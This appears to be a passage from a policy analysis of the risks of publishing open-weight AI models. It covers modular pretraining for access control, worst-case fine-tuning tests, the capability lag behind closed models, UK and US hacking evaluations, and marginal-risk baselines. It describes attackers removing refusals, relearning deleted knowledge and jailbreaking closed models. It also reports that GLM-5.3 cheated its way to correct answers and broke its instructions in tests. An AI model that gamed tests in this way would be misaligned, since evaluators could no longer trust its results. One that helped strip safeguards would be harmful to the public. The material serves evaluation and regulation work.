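Filtering produces a single model with a fixed gap in its knowledge. A company that wanted to sell virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, offers a way to avoid training twice.

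In one method, a developer adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, but the shared weights learn from it only some of the time, so knowledge of virology collects in the modules. After training, the developer can delete the modules for each subject or leave them in. With four subjects, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

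The main test used models of 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and required a fifth as much training as producing five filtered models. Deletion also held up about as well when the researchers tried to reteach the subject. But they used only about half a million tokens to do so, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the ability.

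Real training data are badly labelled, so how well each method copes with missing labels could matter a lot in practice. When the researchers removed half the labels, the modular model performed on the deleted subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered models performed like one 85% of the way through, since much of the unlabelled material had slipped past the filter. Even the modular model was still some way from ignorant of those subjects, though part of its performance was just command of ordinary language.

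For an open release, a developer could publish the model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted users through an interface. That would preserve most of the benefits of openness. But the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The gap between the modular and ordinary models widened with size, but Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters for misuse. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that no Claude model uses the method and that the company is unsure whether any will.

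### Why virology is easier to remove than programming

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. A model can't work out a laboratory protocol from novels and news reports. Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers left out only some virus families, the models got worse at those families and hardly changed on the others, so what the models had learned about one family did little to make up for missing data on another.

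Programming is spread through the training data and is one of the main things customers pay for. A filter could drop texts about breaking into computers, but a model that reads code well, reasons about it and uses a computer would keep most of what it needs to break into them. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The modular experiments don't answer it, because their cybersecurity data were research papers and their code module covered a single uncommon language, so a model without that module can still program in all the common ones.

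Even in science, filters on training data have to be the right breadth. According to Casper and colleagues, filters that remove a whole field have produced more durable gaps in a model's knowledge than filters aimed at niche topics. But broad filters also remove useful knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones.

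Filtering also does little to prevent bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as abusive language. Some models trained without toxic text have turned out to be easier to prompt into producing it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Since safeguards may not last, a developer can at least test how dangerous a model would be without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has skilled engineers and millions of dollars of computing time but cannot build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

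The biology tests covered laboratory troubleshooting, practical know-how and the planning of attacks, and the nonprofit SecureBio ran four more. The hacking tests used competition puzzles and five simulated computer networks. OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, its closed model, and of open-weight models from China. It set the threshold for danger at the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

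On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Its hacking ability barely improved, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed the model had not reached the High capability level in either field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, which OpenAI went on to release.

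On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while an altered version scored above the human expert baseline. Release decisions therefore need tests of an altered version, since testing only the official one would measure refusals that an attacker can remove.

The study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over its rivals, since OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same treatment. It may understate the absolute danger, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and OpenAI did not try putting back the biology texts it had filtered out. The hacking result is the most out of date. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up early, which are general weaknesses that better models can overcome without special training in hacking. The Next Web reported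 that by August 2026 GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks.

In March 2026 Casper and colleagues still knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### What a law could require

A legislator might want to allow publication only if a model's safeguards survive tampering. A regulator would need an agreed test to enforce that, and developers would need a method that passes it, but neither exists yet. Casper and colleagues find that results depend heavily on which attack a tester picks and how it is set up. They also doubt whether anyone can yet build in enough resistance to matter, since thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A weak official test could make things worse by rewarding superficial safeguards.

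Methods of partly open release are no more ready for use. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but researchers don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the model so that it runs only with the developer's help works for networks with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Watermarks in the weights might help investigators trace a model but would not stop anyone from using it.

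So a requirement for durable safeguards would, for now, amount to a ban on publishing any model with seriously dangerous abilities. Such a ban may be justified, but its supporters should argue for it openly rather than rely on a technical fix that developers can't supply.

A regulator could require tests that developers can already run, such as a worst-case test like OpenAI's with a stated budget for the imagined attacker, and refuse release if the altered model crosses a danger threshold. Dario Amodei, in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and mentions modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. Özcan and colleagues propose conditions that tighten as capability rises, eventually restricting some weights to verified users.

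The regulator could also make developers disclose what they filtered and whether the filtering worked. For biology, Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the most dangerous data, so that an attacker who downloads a filtered model has trouble finding the material to retrain it. That could work for data that are still scarce, but not for code or for the virus sequences already in public databases.

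## How far open models trail closed ones

Most safeguards do not survive publication, so a lot depends on the lag between closed and open-weight models. For an open-weight model released on date D with a score of s on some test,

lag = D − T(s)

where T(s) is the date when a closed model first scored s or more on the same test.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On a set of short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 131 days earlier, on 5 February. In a longer simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out 204 days earlier, on 24 November 2025.

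Both comparisons come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has separate comparisons for hacking and for overall ability. A GitHub user, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the same formula to an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Together they give one model five lags:

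| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

Open models can trail closed ones by only a short time and still be much less capable. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

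### General ability

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. For the period since January 2026, it puts the average at four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The extra month is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because Epoch AI recalculated the scale between the two estimates (OpenAI's o3 went from 144 to 147) and small differences in score can change the estimated lag considerably.

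Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 trailed closed models by about five months. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025. If Kimi had scored 1.6 points less, it would have tied with GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi, 148 to 159, includes that lower score.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, gets a similar figure from a different kind of data. The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a human. Mozilla's fit to these data puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

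The newest measurement is from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another Artificial Analysis index, one designed for comparisons over time, and counted from the day the weights became public:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release, in days |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

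Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when it was released. It was still the leading open-weight model 29 days later, on 3 December, but by then it was 93 days behind. The lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. If a developer released a new leading model every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would climb from 64 days to 164 between releases and average 114. Release-day figures alone therefore understate how far behind open models usually are.

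People disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models catch up in about half the time with each new era. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the present era of agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. But three eras are very few data points, and the result depends on which models are compared. Open models took six months to catch up with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

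Extending such trends is risky. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a line through the Artificial Analysis figures and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had not taken the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

### Public and private tests

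A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models most recently trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on the eight private tests, whose questions are secret, and by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model doing so, across about 110 such crossings. The thresholds on each benchmark were usually five percentage points apart.

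The most likely reason is that public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also write thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble them. Either will raise the model's score more than its usefulness. Closed developers can do this too, but the largest have more varied data and more paying customers to learn from, so they probably depend less on benchmarks to guide their work.

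CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models repair real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

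Some of the difference may come from how people run private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models on an outside host instead of the developer's own service, and hosts sometimes run these models badly. Developers of closed models have also had some access to a few of the supposedly private tests. Both problems would make the lag look longer than it is.

The lag also depends on the kind of task. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it narrowly beat GPT-5, then three months old, on one mathematics contest. On two hacking benchmarks it did worse than Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Open models seem to catch up fastest on short questions with definite answers and more slowly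 on work that requires many steps. Such work includes most of what a serious attacker would want, so the general indices are a less reliable guide to the lag on those tasks.

The 17-benchmark analysis also found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In yaroslavvb's figures, the lag peaked at about 10 months in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. Both calculations are reasonable but use different tests, so anyone claiming that the lag is shrinking or growing should name the benchmark.

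### The UK study of hacking ability

For regulation, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the lag in general ability. The most detailed public study of it, by AISI, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time.

The first part used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, web attacks and cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

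The second part was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models start with access to the network and work alone, and AISI gave each one ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new.

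AISI concludes that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It is plausible that the gap has narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on only two models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few test networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it is bad at long projects in general.

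Open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

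Cost per solved task is a better guide than cost per run, since a cheap run may stall before solving the task. DeepSeek V4-Pro did the same work as Opus 4.5 for about a forty-fifth of the price. AISI rented the open models from other hosts, whose prices may differ. The saving tends to be smaller on general tasks. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price.

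The simulated networks have no one defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there may not succeed against a well-protected company. AISI tested only hacking, so its results don't cover biology. They also don't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The lag can be measured only after an open model catches up, as the age of the closed model it has just matched. For a level that no open model has reached, the lag is still unknown and may turn out to be long.

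### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was an early test of whether open models would follow those jumps quickly. The two institutes tested it together and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model receives a flawed version and must build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for reaching milestones, which start with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program and end with arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

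| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | – | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had earlier measured 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Counting back 95 days gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. So Kimi K3 had roughly caught up with GPT-5.5 in general but was still clearly worse at building attacks.

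The single complete run still matters because it showed that Kimi K3 could take over a small, badly defended network by itself, given a way in. Ten attempts are too few to tell how often it would succeed, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But on a real network, each failure would give the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

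Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so the institutes did not need to remove its refusals. They called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it led all open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability, with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the gap is counted from August, the best closed models reached that score around February, before Mythos Preview.

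Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, suggest a shorter lag. Five months earlier, their employer, Anthropic, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. They found that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours caution about open weights, but this finding is compatible with a longer lag on an index, because a model can build complete attacks and still succeed less often than Mythos Preview.

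### Where the measurements go wrong

Closed developers finish training a model well before they sell it, and a lag measured from the release date leaves out that time. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If the model behind Claude Fable 5 was ready in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, the wait was 114 days. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 after another 175 days, which on that assumption was 289 days after the model was ready. Open developers also have delays, though Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights soon after launching it. Limited releases cause a related problem. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so the lag depends on whether it is measured from then or from when the public gets access.

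The measured lag may also be too long because testers don't get the best performance out of open models. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated them because it made no special effort to tune prompts and tools. CAISI found that one prompt recommended by Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. An attacker with the weights can go further and fine-tune the model for the task.

Token limits can also distort the comparison. AISI checked its short tasks with a limit 20 times higher, and the open models still matched the same closed models. But the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. One network run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra runs would help an attacker if the model occasionally succeeds, but hardly at all if it always stalls at the same step.

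Training for benchmarks makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Cheating does too, because a tester who checks only the final answer will count a cheat as a success. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions, although it also carried out some multistage attacks successfully.

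Finally, CAISI and AISI measured the closed models' full ability on ExploitBench with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, whereas ordinary customers use the models with those safeguards on. For someone with bad intentions, a slightly weaker model that complies may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses, so the lag in usable ability could be shorter than any figure here.

### Judging a policy of delay

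The purpose of delaying open releases is to lengthen the period in which a dangerous ability exists only behind a developer's controls. The lag between closed and open models measures that period directly, and defenders have that long to prepare. The number of models blocked or companies fined would be a poor measure of the delay, because one equivalent release elsewhere ends it for everyone.

The measured lags also suggest that withholding a model delays access by less than some theoretical examples assume. Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute imply average waits of about 13 months for sophisticated adversaries and 17 for defenders. If an equivalent open model arrives after three to seven months, neither group has to wait that long.

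A change in the lag is much harder to interpret than the size of the lag. Suppose a closed model reaches some level of capability on 1 January and an open model reaches it on 1 May.

| What happens | Closed model | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1 January | 1 May | 4 months |
| Open developers wait two months | 1 January | 1 July | 6 months |
| Closed developers wait two months | 1 March | 1 May | 2 months |
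| Everyone slows down by two months | 1 March | 1 July | 4 months |

In the third row, the lag halves, but the public gets the ability on the same day as before. In the fourth row, the ability becomes public two months later, but the lag doesn't change. A regulator should therefore track the date of open release as well as the lag.

Measuring a policy's effect on the lag requires knowing what the lag would have been without the policy, which nobody can observe. The lag also changes for reasons other than law. A closed developer may pull ahead with a new training method, rivals may catch up by distilling its models, or a company may change its release schedule. Between 2025 and 2026, the average lag rose by a month on Epoch's general index but fell on AISI's hacking tests, so supporters and opponents of the same policy could each cite a figure in their favor.

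Better evidence would come from tracking results on the same private tests over several generations of models and comparing developers subject to a rule with those who are not. Even then, the countries' open models start at different distances behind closed ones. On 3 December, by Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models and the best American one was 177 days behind. An American ban on publication would therefore have added nothing to the overall lag that day, whereas a Chinese ban could have added 84 days, or fewer if a third country had a model in between.

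Companies can also delay a release without any law. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Current measurements could not detect the effect of a legally required delay that short, since GLM-5.2's lag varied by more than three months depending on the test.

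## How much harm open release adds

Delaying a model is worth the cost only if people could use it to do harm that they can't already do by other means. That extra harm is the marginal risk. It became the usual yardstick for open models after Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which asks anyone who warns of a misuse to work through six steps:

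1. Name the threat, who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Show that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model that describes a disease adds little risk if Wikipedia describes it equally well, and an email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against a framework for assessing added risk and found gaps in six. Those six studies' warnings could still be right, but the studies alone could not show that open models had increased harm.

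They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that criminals had succeeded with an open model. The risk from fake intimate images of real people they judged to be considerable, because the harm was already happening and good defences were hard to find. The method leaves out the benefits of a release and any threat nobody has thought of yet, so it can't settle on its own whether to release a model.

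### The 2024 advice to monitor

The US government applied the same standard. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked for a study of open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, gathered 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter advised against restricting weights "at this time" and recommended that the government instead collect and evaluate evidence, while keeping the option of restricting certain classes of weights later.

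NTIA set a strict test for what counts as a marginal risk. According to its *Background* chapter, the risk has to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines, other technology and smaller AI models, and come from future open models beyond those already released. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another one. It also saw a flaw in its advice, since evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model.

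Much has changed since NTIA advised waiting for more evidence in July 2024. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Open models can now carry out parts of cyberattacks by themselves, and researchers have reported real attackers using them. Evidence is also available earlier than NTIA feared, since gpt-oss and Kimi K3 were both tested before their weights were released. Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives the government some warning too. NTIA recommended measuring that lag, and CAISI's comparisons now help do so. Waiting for evidence made sense in 2024, but a government that still relies on that advice should say what evidence would be enough.

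### What the release is compared with

People who disagree about marginal risk often have different baselines in mind. In an invented example, 1,000 people want to carry out a certain attack. Each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding with a search engine and ordinary tools and a 10% chance with a new open model.

| What the attackers already have | Successes before the release | Successes after | Added by the release |
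|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary tools | 2 | 100 | 98 |
| Also an equally able closed model that blocks 95% of them | 7 | 100 | 93 |
| Also an open model that gives a 9% chance | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Also an equally able open model | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The model is equally capable in every row, but its marginal risk ranges from almost all of the risk to none. The second row depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If they stopped only half of the attackers, there would be 51 successes before the release, and the release would add 49. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and the jailbreaks that Far.ai found support that warning.

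How much harm Kimi K3's release adds also depends on which models it is compared with. It got further through UK AISI and CAISI's simulated company network than GLM-5.2, so it extended what open models could do. But the institutes point out that four publicly released closed models had already completed the whole attack. Kimi K3 is arguably unremarkable compared with those models, but only if attackers can get past the closed models' safeguards.

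*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a small percentage increase in ordinary fraud could do more damage than a large percentage increase in a rare crime.

### The ratchet

Comparing each open model with the last one creates a ratchet. Let C₀ be the capability of the best open model today and Cₙ that of the best one after n more releases. If a regulator allows each release to exceed the previous best by at most d, then

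Cₙ ≤ C₀ + nd

and this limit rises for as long as releases continue. On the imaginary scale where a model becomes dangerous at 80, suppose the best open model scores 50 and the rule allows steps of 5 points. Six releases reach the danger line without breaking the rule. At one release every 100 days, that takes about 20 months.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned of the same process. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces it to the choice of baseline for measuring added risk, which developers often don't state. A pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, is fixed, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available and so rises each time a riskier one is released.

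Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that another open model performed comparably on most tests. If that had been the only criterion, each later developer could have justified its own release by pointing to gpt-oss. But the company also asked whether an altered gpt-oss would reach OpenAI's fixed "High" threshold, and that criterion does not become easier to meet as other companies release models.

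Closed developers use moving baselines too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies referred, openly or implicitly, to competitors' models when judging risk. OpenAI and Anthropic said they might relax their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival and to announce the change. A publisher of open weights can't promise to stay more protective, since users can remove a model's safeguards.

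The reasoning behind these policies is partly sound. If attackers already have an equally good model, withholding another one may not stop them. According to Williams and colleagues, releasing another model leaves misuse risk unchanged only if attackers know about the existing one, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They doubt that the first two conditions always hold, and think it unlikely that a second model never helps. A company also has to judge a rival's model correctly, which is hard when it may be unsure about its own. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

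The reasoning fails completely for accidents. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* gives the hypothetical example of a badly secured virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second, equally careless laboratory opens, the monthly chance rises to 1.99%. The second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first, so the first doesn't excuse it. Misuse is different because someone who wants to cause harm can substitute one dangerous model for another.

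### Fixing the baseline

A rule can stop the ratchet by measuring every release against the same baseline. If the regulator in the example allowed a total increase of 20 points from the starting score of 50, it would block the first release to score above 70, even if that release scored only slightly higher than the one before. The regulator could also set an absolute limit that doesn't depend on other models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two precedents for absolute limits. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

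European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, so the safety standard can rise but not fall. Comparing a new AI model with those already available can lower the standard, because the most dangerous one can become the benchmark.

AI has no accident statistics comparable to those behind the nuclear and aviation limits, so AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for its risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety rather than waiting for precise estimates. This seems reasonable for open weights, because a regulator can relax a threshold that proves too strict but can't retrieve a model released under one that was too lax.

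Z.ai, one of the leading open-weight developers, has accepted part of this. In November, it published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The *Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that small increases can compound and advises developers to review periodically whether the overall trend should change their threshold. It also says that developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses certain "red lines", and that open models should meet a stricter threshold than closed ones.

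But the framework also bases the depth of testing on how a model compares with the most capable closed models, and it calls for only light checks on models well below them. As closed models improve, an open model can become more dangerous in absolute terms and still qualify for light checks. Identifying that danger would then depend on the periodic reviews and red lines. The framework is voluntary, and each developer would carry out its own review.

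A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Suppose Birch, the imaginary developer in country Y, has already published a model that scores 90. A rule in country X that stops Alder at 70 will not lower the public level, and it deprives Alder's customers of a product they can get from Birch. Developers also share the total increase a rule allows, so the first few could use it up and leave none for the rest. A regulator could answer both objections by judging separately whether a model is dangerous, using an absolute test, and whether withholding it would still achieve anything, using a comparison with existing models. If the regulator then allowed the release of a dangerous model, it would have to admit that the public level was already dangerous, which a finding of "no marginal risk" can obscure.

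### Cyberattacks

There is now evidence that attackers use models from open-weight developers. In July, Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking attacker had been using DeepSeek's models to coordinate attacks on organisations in Asia. In August, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) described state-affiliated groups that had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop advanced malware.

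The reports concern real attacks, but they don't show how much harm open release added. The groups may have grown or received more orders in the same period. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own servers, so an attacker could use them without the published weights. Groups that work for the Chinese state could perhaps get a Chinese company's model even if it had never been published. Publication probably matters more for criminals without such connections, but the evidence about them is thinner. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, a hacking model that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and runs on private machines. Kapoor and colleagues had seen similar advertisements a year earlier but could not tell whether the products relied on open models.

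Laboratory results are much clearer about what the models can do. De Gregorio relies heavily on a test in which DeepSeek R1 answered over 90% of questions about offensive hacking correctly, but the questions were multiple choice, and knowing about an attack is easier than carrying one out. In more recent tests, models have to carry out attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has seen so far from an openly available model. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding of low marginal risk is therefore out of date as a description of capability. It is still uncertain whether observed harm has risen to match.

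### Biological weapons

Nearly all the evidence on biology comes from tests, including uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from early 2024 that found models gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker would still have to do the practical work, and that it may be better to intervene at later stages.

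Both studies are old and tested access to information. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss came closer to the practical work, but Wallace and colleagues still placed the altered model below the company's danger threshold. Eight months later, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before adding safeguards.

Capability has risen since the reassuring studies, but none of these works describes a biological attack carried out with an open model. The lack of an observed attack is weaker evidence of safety than the lack of an observed rise in fraud would be, because fraud is common enough for a rise to show up in statistics. The first biological attack could start a pandemic that kills millions of people, so a regulator has to rely on tests.

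A better uplift study would give novices a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. One group would use only the internet, another a closed model with its safeguards on, and a third an open model with its refusals removed. The difference between the second and third groups would estimate what open release adds. Comparing the third group with users of the best earlier open model would show what the newest release adds. Tests on the models alone can't measure either difference, because they leave out the person who has to understand the advice and act on it.

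### Abusive imagery

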